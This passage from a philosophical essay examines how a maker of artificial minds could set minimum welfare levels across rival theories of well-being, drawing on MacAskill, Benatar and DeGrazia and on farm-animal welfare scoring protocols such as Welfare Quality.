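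Requiring a minimum on every theory would not by itself solve the monoculture problem, since the maker could copy the best design that passes. But in a large population, a hedonist who accepted MacAskill's proposal would lose less from this floor than a linear hedonist. Once there were enough copies of the most efficient mind, further copies would add little. This hedonist would lose much only if some kinds of experience could not occur in any mind that met the other minimums. MacAskill's default is to count experiences and not whole lives, so the same kind of blissful moment is worth as much in a mind with friends as in a Bliss mind. In small populations the proposal is approximately linear and this advantage disappears. MacAskill says he chose its mathematical structure partly because it gives the results he wants, so the proposal is weak evidence that duplicates are worth less.

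Each of these percentages compares a supporter's outcome with that supporter's own best, so we can't use them to tell who loses more. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against putting theories on a common scale by treating their best feasible outcomes as equally good. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe that people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who learned this and used that method should have cut the weight of a linear view to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a linear hedonist's 6 per cent could be a much greater loss than an easily satisfied preference theorist's 15 per cent.

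### How many designs remain

Another way to measure the rule's burden is to count the designs it excludes. Suppose that a design's score on each theory is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the scores are independent, and every minimum is 0.3. A design then has a 70 per cent chance of passing on any one theory. Its chance of passing on all of them is 34 per cent (0.7³) if there are three theories and 17 per cent (0.7⁵) if there are five. If a maker drew ten designs at random, the chance that none met every minimum would be 1.5 per cent with three theories and 16 per cent with five.

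The result depends heavily on the scores being independent. If they rose and fell together perfectly, as they roughly do in human lives, 70 per cent of designs would pass however many theories there were. If each design failed on at most one theory, only 10 per cent would pass with three theories. With five theories, some designs would have to fail on more than one. The share of designs forbidden is also a crude measure of what the maker loses. A maker who needs one good design and can search through thousands loses little if two thirds are forbidden, unless those include the few that are far better than the rest.

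Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar set-up for a different purpose. They treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile 0.48. One low factor can make the product low even when the others are high. In their example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021.

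If a mind's well-being were a product like this, as it might be on some hybrid theories, we would lose very little by imposing the conjunctive floor. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smallest of them, so the floor would exclude only designs worth 0.3 or less overall. In the five-factor case, the 17 per cent of designs that pass would contain 62 per cent of the total value of all designs. The floor would also catch the flaw that an average hides in the six-factor example.

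If well-being is the product of several factors, however, a low minimum on each would not guarantee much. A mind that scored 0.3 on each of five factors would have a well-being of about 0.002. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, a reader objected that if value is so fragile, fixing a few factors still leaves the future a long way from the best. The reply was that this depends on whether there are five factors or a hundred. For the maker of a mind, though, even five are enough to make low minimums nearly worthless under this model.

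The toy model doesn't suit someone choosing between rival theories, because a low score on a false theory doesn't make a life worse. If hedonism is true, a mind with 1.0 on hedonism and 0.1 on four other theories has a superb life, and the floor would have prevented it. The toy model therefore supports the floor for people who think a good life needs several things at once, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone else.

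### Good lives that nobody may create

The objections so far come from people who believe in one theory and dislike accommodating the others. But supporters of every theory could also object together. Consider Modest, a design that scores 0.2 on hedonism, preference theory and objective-list theory. A Modest mind has a life worth living on all three theories, yet the conjunctive floor forbids the design, even though the floor is meant to respect every theory.

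Suppose the maker can run five Modest minds for the price of one All-rounder. On the total view, the five Modest minds are worth 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 on each theory, while the All-rounder is worth 0.35 on hedonism and objective-list theory and 0.4 on preference theory. Forbidding Modest therefore loses 60 to 65 per cent of the total value, whichever theory is true.

Critical-level views, which count a life below some positive level of welfare as making things worse, give a different answer if that level is high enough. If the critical level is *c*, the five Modest minds are worth 5(0.2 − *c*) on hedonism and the All-rounder is worth 0.35 − *c*, so the Modest minds are better only when *c* is below about 0.16. At *c* = 0.3 they are worth −0.5 and the All-rounder 0.05, so someone with that view would choose the All-rounder, as the floor requires. Variable-value views combine a population's average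 well-being with its total, and extra people add less and less as numbers grow. In a very large population, the All-rounders would therefore be better because their average is higher.

The floor is a different kind of rule from a critical-level view, even when the two agree. On a critical-level view, enough All-rounders can make up for a Modest mind, so a maker could create one if it helped the others enough. The floor doesn't allow this. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in a note that we could interpret a critical-level view as the total view plus the belief that death is bad in itself. A mind would then need enough well-being to make up for its eventual death, which is a reason for a minimum above neutral that doesn't rely on rights. This reason is stronger for minds that their makers run for an hour and then delete than for minds that never die.

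People who want the future to contain as many good lives as possible will think the floor is a serious mistake. According to Shulman and Bostrom, many views that value creating good new lives imply that failing to create super-beneficiaries would drastically reduce the value of the future, and would even be an existential catastrophe. The most efficient super-beneficiaries might be specialists like Bliss, or minds that need few resources, like Modest. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society too anxious to avoid moral error could become overbearing and risk-averse, and so do great harm. They do not have welfare floors in mind, but a rule that gives several theories a veto is an obvious candidate for this kind of excessive caution.

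A related objection is that nobody can know in advance which lives are worth living. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill's colour wheel for assuming that a theorist can map valuable experiences before anyone has had them. It appeals to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people learn which lives are good through "experiments in living". A conjunctive floor relies on several theories instead of one, but philosophers developed all of them with human lives in mind, and a new kind of mind might flourish in a way that none of them covers. However, Mill's experimenters tried out their own ways of life, whereas the maker of a mind experiments on somebody else, who can't decline to take part.

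Those who care most about suffering can reply that a mind that never exists does not miss its good life. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Taken strictly, this has implications that most people reject, such as that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. More moderate, asymmetric views hold that there are strong reasons not to create lives that are worse than nothing, but no comparable reasons to create good ones. If such a view is correct, we lose nothing by forbidding Modest. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a version on which the future as a whole must contain more happiness than misery. Someone who held it might want Modest minds, to offset bad lives elsewhere.

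The gap between neutral and the minimum is also a margin for error. If the maker's estimate of well-being could be wrong by 0.25, a Modest mind might really be at −0.05, while an All-rounder would be at 0.1 or better. This matters a great deal on some of the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, on which the value of good things has an upper limit and bad things are counted separately. In one of their examples, a civilisation fills all 10²² stars that it can reach, and one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. On such a view, it achieves less than half of the possible value, however good the rest is. Someone who held this view would give up a vast number of Modest lives to avoid a few miserable ones.

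But that argument supports only a generous margin above misery. It gives no reason to require knowledge or friendship, and requiring them could make the outcome worse in the eyes of someone whose main concern is suffering. An All-rounder has friends it could lose and wishes that could be disappointed, whereas a Bliss mind has no friends and few wishes. *The Reified Referent*, a response to MacAskill by a writer who cares more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness, raises a similar worry that variety can widen the range of feelings minds have at the expense of stability and perhaps tranquillity. Someone mainly concerned with suffering might well prefer Bliss to All-rounder, and might prefer creating nobody to either.

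## Which theories count, and how high each minimum is set

The conjunctive floor forbids Modest only because the maker set every minimum at 0.3, and a theory can rule out a design only if the maker's credence in that theory reaches the plausibility bar. The rule doesn't specify the minimums or the bar, so makers who choose them badly could end up permitting almost any mind or forbidding all of them.

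### The plausibility bar

When credence in hedonism falls below the bar, Scholar becomes acceptable. A rise in credence can just as suddenly make every design unacceptable. Suppose the bar is 0.05 and the maker has a credence of 0.04 in a religious theory on which nobody lives well without knowing God. None of the maker's designs has a religious life, but this doesn't rule them out while the credence is below the bar. If the maker then reads a persuasive book and the credence rises to 0.06, every design becomes unacceptable, including All-rounder.

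Raising the bar keeps out more theories like this one, but it can also leave the rule requiring nothing. Credences add up to 1, so at most ten theories can reach a bar of 0.1. Suppose a maker with that bar is so unsure about well-being that they divide their credence equally among twenty theories. Each gets 0.05, none counts, and the rule accepts every design, even a mind that spends its life in agony. The rule is meant to hedge against doubt, but it would then give the least protection to minds created by the makers with the most doubt about well-being.

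A maker could instead include theories in order of credence until they covered 90 per cent of the total. The confused maker would include eighteen of the twenty, but would have no reason to leave out any particular two.

### Counting theories

Whether a theory is plausible enough to count also depends on how finely the maker divides theories. My Favourite Theory has the same problem, but under the conjunctive floor the division also changes how much welfare a mind must have.

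Suppose All-rounder's score of 0.35 on objective-list theory is the average of 0.5 for knowledge, 0.35 for friendship and 0.2 for autonomy. If the maker treats objective-list theory as one theory on which these goods can make up for one another, All-rounder passes. But the maker might instead split their credence between three one-item lists, with 0.15 on knowledge, 0.12 on friendship and 0.08 on autonomy. With a credence bar of 0.05, all three lists count and All-rounder fails because it has too little autonomy. With a bar of 0.1, the autonomy list no longer counts and All-rounder passes. If the maker divides the same total credence of 0.35 equally among seven lists, each gets 0.05 and none reaches a bar of 0.1. The floor then requires no objective goods at all, although the maker still thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that some objective list is true.

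Philosophers disagree about how to divide the theories. Christopher Woodard thinks the usual division into three is too narrow and confusing, and proposes two classifications instead. One sorts theories by which things make up well-being, and the other by why those things do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being draws the same distinction within hedonism. Substantive hedonists believe that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and explanatory hedonists believe that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. A substantive hedonist who thinks pleasure is good only because it fulfils our nature is therefore not an explanatory hedonist.

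A maker setting a floor can ignore theories' explanations of why things are good. Two hedonists who disagree about why pleasure is good will reject the same designs, so the maker can add together the credences in their views before applying the bar. List theories are harder to combine because they differ in what they include. The maker could add up credence by requirement instead of by theory. If all seven lists imply that no life without friendship is decent, the maker has a credence of 0.35 that a decent life requires friendship, however many lists that credence is divided among. But the maker still has to decide when two requirements are the same. A theory that requires one close friend and a theory that requires several both rule out a hermit's life, but only the second rules out the life of a couple who see nobody else.

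### Benatar's argument that no life is good enough

The conjunctive floor forbids creating any mind if it includes a theory on which no possible life reaches the minimum. Antifrustrationism is one such theory. On this view, satisfying a desire only removes the bad of having it unsatisfied, so even a mind that always got what it wanted would be no better than neutral.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar reaches a similar result without relying on one unusual theory. He argues that even the best human lives go very badly whether we accept hedonism, preference theory or objective-list theory.

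On hedonism, he points out that people spend much of an ordinary day hungry, thirsty, tired, too hot, too cold or in need of a toilet, and that many pleasures are only relief from such states. In the short essay *No life is good* (Philosophy Press), he adds that chronic pain is common but chronic pleasure does not exist, and that almost nobody would accept an hour of the worst pain in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure.

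On preference theory, people who desire something they lack have to go without it for a while before they can get it. The satisfaction often doesn't last, and a new desire soon replaces the old one. On objective-list theory, even the best-educated people know only a tiny fraction of what there is to know. Benatar thinks the usual lists look attainable only because people wrote them with human limits in mind. Most people think it tragic to die at forty but not at ninety, and he suggests this is only because nobody lives to 240.

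Most people say their lives are going well, but Benatar thinks their judgments are unreliable. Psychologists have found that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adapt to misfortune, and judge their lives by comparison with other people's. Because of that comparison, they overlook hardships that everyone shares. Benatar thinks a life can be too bad to start and still be worth continuing, so he doesn't conclude that people should end their lives.

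Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, answers that some people have lives that are good on all three theories. They have no severe chronic pain, they love and are loved, they like their work, and they achieve most of what matters to them. One such person would refute a claim about all lives. Even if each unit of bad counts for more than each unit of good, a life with a great deal of good and little bad is still good overall.

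Landau also objects to counting desires as if they were all equally important. Edison reportedly failed more than nine thousand times before he developed an effective battery. If each failure left a desire unsatisfied, he had more than nine thousand frustrated desires and one satisfied desire, but inventing the battery surely made his life better. People are also far from omniscient, but they could have known as little as worms do. Landau sees no more reason to call human lives bad because they could be much better than to call them good because they could be much worse.

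DeGrazia (2010), in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, thinks Benatar relies on crude versions of the theories of well-being. A plausible hedonism would focus less on sensations than on how people feel about their lives, so someone who is slightly hungry can feel fine. DeGrazia accepts that people overestimate how well they are doing. But nearly everyone is glad to have been born, and he thinks it would take a compelling argument to show that they are all so badly mistaken.

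These replies are convincing about at least some human lives. The case for designed minds is stronger still, because many of Benatar's complaints are about human biology, and a designed mind need not get hungry or decline after its early twenties. Benatar says that a life in which benefits came quickly and harms slowly would be "fantastically better". The maker could also give the mind only wishes that will come true, but Benatar wouldn't accept that as an improvement. If having only satisfiable desires were as good as satisfying the desires one already has, a miserable person could make their life splendid by coming to want its miseries. Only his comparison with perfect knowledge would count against every possible design, since any mind someone could build would know very little of what there is to know.

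Benatar uses the usual three theories of well-being and sets a higher standard on each, so a bar that applies only to theories will not exclude his view. Suppose the maker treats each combination of a theory and a standard as a separate view, and gives Benatar's standard a fifth of the credence in each theory. With credences of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the pessimistic versions get 0.08, 0.05 and 0.07. None of them reaches a bar of 0.1. But every design fails all three, so a maker who adds up credence by requirement gets a total of 0.20 and may not create any mind. Adding up credence keeps the friendship requirement from being dropped, but it also makes pessimism harder to exclude.

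In a separate argument, restated in *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing, but not the reverse. This is a claim about how existence compares with non-existence, so it doesn't belong on a list of theories of well-being, but a maker who accepted it would have no use for a welfare minimum. DeGrazia rejects the argument because he thinks only beings who exist at some time have interests, so the absence of pain is neither good nor bad for somebody who never exists.

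Even if Benatar is right, the argument may not apply to every artificial mind. According to DeGrazia, Benatar would be indifferent between never existing and a life that contained nothing bad. No human has such a life, but a mind that felt only the "gradients of bliss" David Pearce proposes might come close.

### Theories that combine the others

Hybrid theories make the conjunctive floor harder to meet in a different way, because on them it matters how the parts of a life fit together. Parfit suggests at the end of his appendix that knowledge, reasoning, mutual love and the awareness of beauty might be good for people who strongly want them. Shelly Kagan has explored a similar view, on which well-being consists in enjoying things that are truly good. Such theories respect the resonance constraint and also require that what someone enjoys or wants be worth enjoying or wanting. Scholar's joyless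 learning fails the resonance constraint, and the grass-counter's hobby is not worthwhile enough.

A life can meet a separate minimum on each of the three theories without being decent on a hybrid theory. Imagine a mind called Patchwork that gets great pleasure from listening to radio static, wants at least fourteen stars to exist and knows a great deal of physics. It has no interest in physics, doesn't want the static and doesn't enjoy the thought of the stars. The table shows invented scores for each part of its life.

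| Part of Patchwork's life | Enjoyment | Satisfied preferences | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio static | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourteen stars | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Physics | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Patchwork meets a minimum of 0.3 on all three theories. A simple way to score a life on a hybrid view like Kagan's is to take the smaller of the enjoyment and the objective good in each part of the life, and add the results. Patchwork gets 0 for the static, the stars and physics. If it got the same enjoyment from physics instead of static, its hybrid score would be 0.4, and its totals on the three separate theories would not change.

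A hybrid minimum may require little sacrifice if the maker designs for it from the start. But All-rounder's scores of 0.35, 0.4 and 0.35 don't show whether its pleasures are connected to its projects and friends. A maker who gives hybrid theories enough credence has to check this separately.

Some hybrid theories do not require subjective and objective elements to occur together. Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, rejects that requirement because it excludes too many good things. On her theory, both subjective and objective goods make a life better, and the story of the life matters too. She uses this theory to answer Benatar, whose pessimism she thinks is more plausible than many philosophers admit. Since a theory that recognises more kinds of good may also recognise more kinds of bad, she relies mainly on the story, in which later well-being can redeem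 earlier suffering. That would help with a long human life, but a mind that its maker runs for a single task and then deletes has hardly any time for later well-being.

Patchwork's life has nothing bad in it. Suppose that static pained it instead, and that it enjoyed physics. If well-being is enjoying what is truly good, the obvious counterpart is that ill-being is suffering from what is truly bad. Static isn't truly bad, so on this view pain from static, however severe, would not make Patchwork's life any worse, which is hard to believe.

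### What is bad for a mind

Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that hybrid theories in general give an implausible account of ill-being, and that no theory of what is good for someone automatically provides a theory of what is bad for them. He imagines a terrible back pain that stops him from reaching an ice cream stand. Missing the pleasure of the ice cream is clearly not all that is wrong, because he also suffers the pain. A maker needs an account of what is bad for someone on each theory before deciding where that theory's neutral level lies.

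On hedonism, the maker has to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given pain. Mathison argues that pain lowers well-being more than equally intense pleasure raises it. Suppose a mind has 0.6 units of pleasure and 0.3 of pain. If they count equally, its score is 0.3 and it just meets a minimum of 0.3. If pain counts double, its score is 0 and its life is only neutral.

Versions of preference theory differ on whether failing to get what one wants is bad or only the absence of something good. Parfit's summing version gives unfulfilled desires negative numbers. Mathison prefers to count aversions, the negative counterpart of desires, so that a life goes worse when something the person is averse to happens. The Scholar that proves sixteen of its twenty lesser results but never its theorem gets only 2 on Parfit's method. On the aversion account it gets 16, unless it is also averse to failing.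 If it is averse to never proving the theorem, with a strength of 10, the total is 6. The same life can therefore be barely above neutral on one account of frustration and well above it on another.

On objective-list theory, what counts as bad depends on the item on the list. Mathison argues that autonomy has no bad counterpart, so even a complete lack of it is neutral. If he is right, being built to serve cannot by itself push a contented servant like Valet below neutral, though it might keep Valet from reaching a decent minimum. Knowledge has several possible opposites, and Mathison thinks only some of them are bad in themselves. A maker who thought plain ignorance was bad would have to put Bliss below neutral instead of at 0.

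Philosophers have written far less about ill-being than about well-being. The Global Priorities Institute asks in its research agenda whether gaps in philosophers' understanding of ill-being make it harder to tell whose lives are above zero, and Mathison's examples suggest that they do.

### Neutral, decent and human minimums

Setting the minimum at neutral is harder than it may seem, because every obvious description of the neutral level favours one of the theories. A life whose feelings are no better or worse than dreamless sleep is neutral on hedonism. A life that an informed person would neither choose nor refuse is neutral on a kind of preference theory. A life in which betrayal and ignorance offset friendship and knowledge is neutral on an objective-list theory. Describing a neutral life as exactly as good as never existing doesn't help either, because, as DeGrazia points out, never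 existing is not a state that anyone is in.

Asking people about their own lives might not settle how high to set the minimum either. Benatar argues that a life has to be better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing. Most people think life without a limb is well worth continuing, but many of them also think it better not to create somebody who will lack one. DeGrazia doubts the distinction, and suggests that the judgement about creation may be an ethical one about what parents should do, which can be correct even if the child's life would be good. If Benatar is right, though, a maker who relied on people's willingness to go on living would set the minimum too low.

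Once the maker has found the neutral level, a floor there rules out very little. Bliss, Easy Wants, Scholar, All-rounder and Modest score 0 or more on every theory, so they would pass. Host would fail because its constant unease gives it −0.1 on hedonism. A floor at neutral therefore excludes only lives that are bad on at least one theory, which would satisfy someone concerned only with preventing misery.

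A decent minimum has to depend on more than how far the good exceeds the bad. Benatar compares a life with 15 units of good and 5 of bad to one with 70 units of good and 50 of bad. The second has the higher balance, 20 compared with 10, but he thinks one could reasonably judge it worse if those 50 units were unbearable. A maker who agreed would set two limits under hedonism, a minimum balance and a maximum amount of suffering. An objective list theory could similarly include a limit on severe betrayal.

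A human benchmark would spare the maker much of this work. The maker could describe a good human life of the kind Landau has in mind, estimate how good it is on each theory, and use those levels as the minimums, without having to find a zero point or the best achievable life.

Benatar thinks it is a mistake to judge human lives by human standards. He imagines a species called *Homo infortunatus*, whose members suffer much more than most people but have some pleasures. When someone remarks that they live badly, an optimist among them answers that beings with much better lives would not be infortunati. That may be true, but it doesn't make their lives any better. DeGrazia replies that a good life for human beings must depend on what sort of creature they are, and that people are social, goal-pursuing, beauty-appreciating and fun-loving.

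DeGrazia's reply is plausible for human beings, who did not choose their nature, but it would be dangerous to extend it to minds that somebody designs. If a mind's good depends only on what sort of creature it is, a maker can lower the standard by making a creature with modest capacities, and then say that it is doing very well for its kind. The maker would be like the optimist in Benatar's story, but would also be at fault for having created the species. A human benchmark avoids this problem only if the maker applies it to every mind. The benchmark may then be unfair to some unfamiliar minds that flourish without friends or projects, but the maker can't lower it by designing a different mind.

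### Weaker versions of the rule

A maker could keep several minimums but weaken the consequence of falling short of one. The table shows the original four designs under four weaker rules, with credences of 0.40 in hedonism, 0.25 in preference theory and 0.35 in objective-list theory.

| Rule | Acceptable designs |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive floor, every minimum at 0.3 | All-rounder |
| Minimums scaled to credence | All-rounder |
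| Ban only on scores below 0.05 | Easy Wants, Scholar, All-rounder |
| Passing on two theories of three | Scholar, All-rounder |
| Total credence in failed theories at most 0.25 | All-rounder |

Scaling each theory's minimum to its credence is meant to remove the sudden jump at the bar. The most credible theory keeps the full minimum of 0.3 and the others get proportionally less, so the minimums are 0.30 for hedonism, about 0.26 for objective-list theory and about 0.19 for preference theory. Without a bar, however, even a theory with a tiny credence has a minimum slightly above zero, so a design that scores 0 on it fails, and pessimistic theories would still rule out every mind.

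Scaled minimums also depend on how the maker counts theories. If the maker divides hedonism into four equally credible versions, objective-list theory becomes the most credible theory and each version of hedonism has a minimum of only about 0.086. Scholar then passes with its score of 0.1. A deeper objection is that if preference theory is true, the mind needs 0.3 for a decent life, however much the maker doubts that theory.

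A ban only on severe shortfalls is easier to defend, because a mind that gets 0.29 has much less to complain of than one that gets nothing. But if the maker tolerates a shortfall of up to 0.25 on each theory, the result is a conjunctive floor at 0.05, with the same bar and the same problem with counting.

Another way to make severity matter is to multiply each shortfall by the credence in the theory and add the results. Scholar's only shortfall is 0.2 on hedonism, so its total is 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08, compared with 0.13 for Bliss and 0.15 for Easy Wants. Splitting a theory into identical versions doesn't change the totals, and a small change in credence has only a small effect. But the maker has to assume that a shortfall of 0.1 is equally serious on every theory, and one of the conjunctive floor's main advantages was that it didn't need such comparisons. Fanaticism could also return, since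 an improbable theory with an enormous shortfall would determine the result.

The rule that resembles Archard's standard for rights requires a mind to pass on two of the three theories, which prevents a single strange theory from ruling out everything. Some measures of poverty similarly count how many kinds of deprivation a household has. But the rule ignores credence, so Scholar would pass even if the maker were 90 per cent sure of hedonism. The result also depends on how the theories are counted. If the three one-item lists replace objective-list theory, there are five theories, and a majority is three. A mind with knowledge, friends and autonomy would then pass on all three lists even if it had no pleasure and none of its wishes came true. The rule also doesn't help against Benatar, whose standard excludes human lives on all three theories.

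The limit on total credence in failed theories, which fits Archard's right to a reasonable prospect of a decent life, handles these problems best. Dividing a theory into versions doesn't change the total if the versions agree about the design. The confused maker with twenty theories would reject a design that fell short on six, because those six have a total credence of 0.30. If the religious theory's credence rose from 0.04 to 0.06, All-rounder's total would rise by 0.02 and it would still pass. The rule still has a cut-off, but a single theory determines the result only when its credence is high or a design is already near the limit.

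Pessimism then counts against every design but need not exclude them all. Suppose the maker is undecided among the three one-item lists and gives a tenth of the credence in each theory to a version that uses Benatar's standard. All-rounder falls short on these pessimistic versions, which have a total credence of 0.10, and on the ordinary version of the autonomy list, which has 0.072. The sum is 0.172, so All-rounder passes. If the pessimistic versions get a fifth of the credence, the sum is 0.20 + 0.064 = 0.264, and All-rounder fails. The maker could still build a mind with more autonomy. Once the credence in Benatar's standard passes 0.25, no design is acceptable, and a maker who thinks it that likely that every life falls short has a good reason not to create any.

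## Two existing standards with a minimum on every dimension

Two existing standards give some evidence on how many cases a real rule with several minimums rejects and how people choose the minimums, which we can't learn from the invented mind designs considered so far. Welfare Quality, a European protocol for assessing farm animals, scores each farm on four principles and requires a minimum on every one. The Alkire-Foster method, which economists use to measure poverty, sets a cut-off for each dimension of a person's life and counts how many cut-offs the person falls below.

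### Three conceptions of animal welfare

People who study farm animals also disagree about what well-being is. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes three conceptions of welfare. On the first, an animal does well if its health, growth and bodily systems are normal. On the second, it does well if it feels well, meaning that it enjoys normal pleasures and is free of prolonged or intense fear and pain. On the third, it does well if it lives a natural life, using the abilities and behaviour that its species evolved.

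The conception based on feelings is close to hedonism. The other two are more like objective-list theory, because they allow health or natural behaviour to be good for an animal even if it makes no difference to how the animal feels. In *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare*, Veissier, Jensen and colleagues (2011) sort the theories as philosophers do, into hedonism, preference satisfaction and perfectionism, the view that an animal does well by realising the potential of its species. They add that animal scientists usually treat an animal's preferences as evidence of its feelings, so in practice the dispute is between a theory about experience and a theory about the animal's nature.

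Observers can agree on the facts about animals and still disagree about their welfare. Fraser and colleagues imagine three people looking at the same sows, which live tethered in stalls. The first says the sows' welfare is high because they are well fed, healthy and reproducing efficiently. The second says it is poor because their calls suggest frustration and they escape whenever they can. The third also says it is poor, because the stalls prevent natural behaviour.

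In *Understanding animal welfare*, Fraser compares two reviews of research on stalls that keep sows from walking or socialising for most of pregnancy. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union (EU) found serious welfare problems even in the best stall systems, and the EU then passed a directive banning the stalls from 2013. Soon afterwards, Australian scientists reviewed much the same research and concluded that stalls could meet pigs' welfare requirements. Fraser thinks both groups were capable and thorough but disagreed about values.

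He also gives cases in which pursuing one kind of welfare damaged another. Outdoor pig units give the animals fresh air and freedom but can lose many newborn piglets, and chickens on organic farms can have high levels of parasites. The psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys alone in cages to protect them from disease. Their physical health was excellent, but as they grew up they stared into space, circled their cages and rocked with their heads in their hands.

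None of these cases shows that the conceptions are incompatible. Alex Stolba and David Wood-Gush released pigs in a wooded area, watched them, and then designed a commercial pen with peat for rooting, logs to push against and secluded places to give birth. They claimed that the pen significantly improved the pigs' welfare. Others disagreed, partly because fewer newborn piglets survived than in well-run confinement systems. The pen gave the pigs a more natural life but somewhat worse health. A better or more expensive pen might have provided both a natural life and good health.

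Fraser and colleagues trace such conflicts to a mismatch between an animal's adaptations and its surroundings. A calf that drinks from a bucket gets enough milk but may still badly want to suck. Pigs do little to avoid air containing enough ammonia to damage their lungs. In surroundings like those where the species evolved, an animal's adaptations mostly fit the challenges it faces, and when they fall short, as in extreme cold, the animal usually both feels and functions badly. We can expect theories of well-being to agree about ordinary human lives for much the same reason. Farmers cause the mismatch by changing the animal's surroundings, while the maker of a mind could cause one by changing the mind. The maker could also prevent a mismatch by leaving out a desire like the calf's wish to suck, which a farmer cannot easily do.

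Some writers think the dispute has become less important. According to *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, the three conceptions seemed to be competing frameworks until about a decade before it appeared, but scientists now widely accept that functioning and feelings are integrated parts of one body. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* takes the same view and keeps natural living as a benchmark for judging restrictions on animals' behaviour. But knowing how feelings and functioning affect each other doesn't settle whether lung damage that a pig never notices makes its life worse. *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* cites Fraser's point that some defenders of natural living value it for its own sake. According to Veissier and colleagues, many ordinary citizens hold this view and would still object to indoor housing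 if they knew that the animals would feel just as good there.

### How Welfare Quality combines its scores

The scientists behind Welfare Quality had to decide whether to rely on one conception of welfare or several. Veissier and colleagues explain that a single theory would probably produce a more consistent set of indicators, but anyone who rejected the theory would feel that the scores ignored their views. The project began with one theory and ended with indicators meant to cover more than one. Among other changes, the scientists added outdoor access and the amount of space, because citizens cared about both and their effects were hard to measure directly on the animals. They broadened the standard so that more people would accept it, not because they gave some credence to each theory.

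*Overall assessment of animal welfare* (Botreau, Veissier and Perny, 2009) describes how the protocol works. Assessors collect 30 to 60 measurements, depending on the type of animal, and turn them into scores on 12 criteria, such as absence of disease and expression of social behaviour. Each score runs from 0 (the worst situation) to 100 (the ideal), and 50 means neither good nor bad. The criteria then combine into four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour.

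A simple average would let a very good score on one criterion cancel a very bad score on another. The protocol uses a formula that strongly limits this. The reason, according to *Aggregation of measures to produce an overall assessment of animal welfare*, is that good health, for example, cannot fully compensate for depriving an animal of its normal behaviour. The farm's four principle scores then place it in the highest category whose conditions it meets:

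| Category | Minimum on all four principles | Higher score required on some |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | 80 on two |
| Enhanced | 20 | 55 on two |
| Acceptable | 10 | 20 on three |
| Not classified | None | None |

Botreau and colleagues also considered a unanimity rule, under which a farm would have needed at least 80 on every principle to be excellent, 55 to be enhanced and 20 to be acceptable. They tested several rules on 69 dairy farms in Austria, Germany and Italy, and compared some of the results with observers' general impressions of the farms. The rule they adopted was a compromise between opinions about what each category should mean and what farms could realistically achieve. A farm that scores 60 on three principles and 12 on the fourth is acceptable under the adopted rule but would not be classified under unanimity.

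A maker of minds could copy this structure by setting two levels for each theory of well-being. If every design had to reach 0.15 on all three theories and 0.3 on at least two, All-rounder would pass. Scholar would fail because it scores only 0.1 on hedonism, but a similar design that scored 0.2 on hedonism would pass. Using two levels would make the conjunctive floor less strict without allowing a design to score very low on any theory.

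*Animal welfare assessment protocol for quails reared for meat production* keeps Welfare Quality's category limits but applies them to a weighted average, with 15 per cent for feeding, 30 each for housing and health, and 25 for behaviour. A farm that scored 5 on feeding and 75 on everything else would average 64.5. The quail protocol would put it in the second-best category, although its feeding is almost as bad as the scale allows. Welfare Quality's rule would leave it unclassified.

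Welfare Quality's limits are less demanding than the category names suggest. Botreau and colleagues set the lowest limit at 20 because they had told the experts that a farm below 20 would not be acceptable. They chose 55 because it was slightly above the midpoint, and 80 to mirror 20. A farm that scores 30 on every principle is therefore acceptable, although every score is worse than "neither good nor bad". A promise of a decent minimum for created minds would require a much higher limit on this scale.

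### How many farms reach each category

Four published assessments of cattle farms show the effects of these limits in practice. *A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers* covers 60 farms, and *A Results-Oriented Approach for the Animal Welfare Measure* covers 115. *The Welfare of Dairy Cows in Pasture, Free Stall, and Compost Barn* compares 51 Brazilian farms, and *Dairy cows welfare quality in tie-stall housing system* compares 80 farms that tether their cows, half of which give the cows access to exercise.

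| Farms assessed | Excellent | Enhanced | Acceptable | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 farms chosen to differ in welfare | 0 | 5 | 52 | 3 |
| 115 farms in a European project | 8 | 64 | 42 | 1 |
| 51 Brazilian farms | 0 | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| 80 farms with tethered cows | 0 | 16 | 50 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 306 farms were excellent, and 35 (about 11 per cent) fell below acceptable. The farms are not a representative sample, and the share below acceptable ranged from under 1 per cent in the European project to a third in Brazil. Still, the figures suggest that most candidates can pass a rule with a low minimum on every principle. The excellent category requires two scores of 80 as well as a minimum of 55 on every principle, so the minimum may not be the main reason so few farms reached it.

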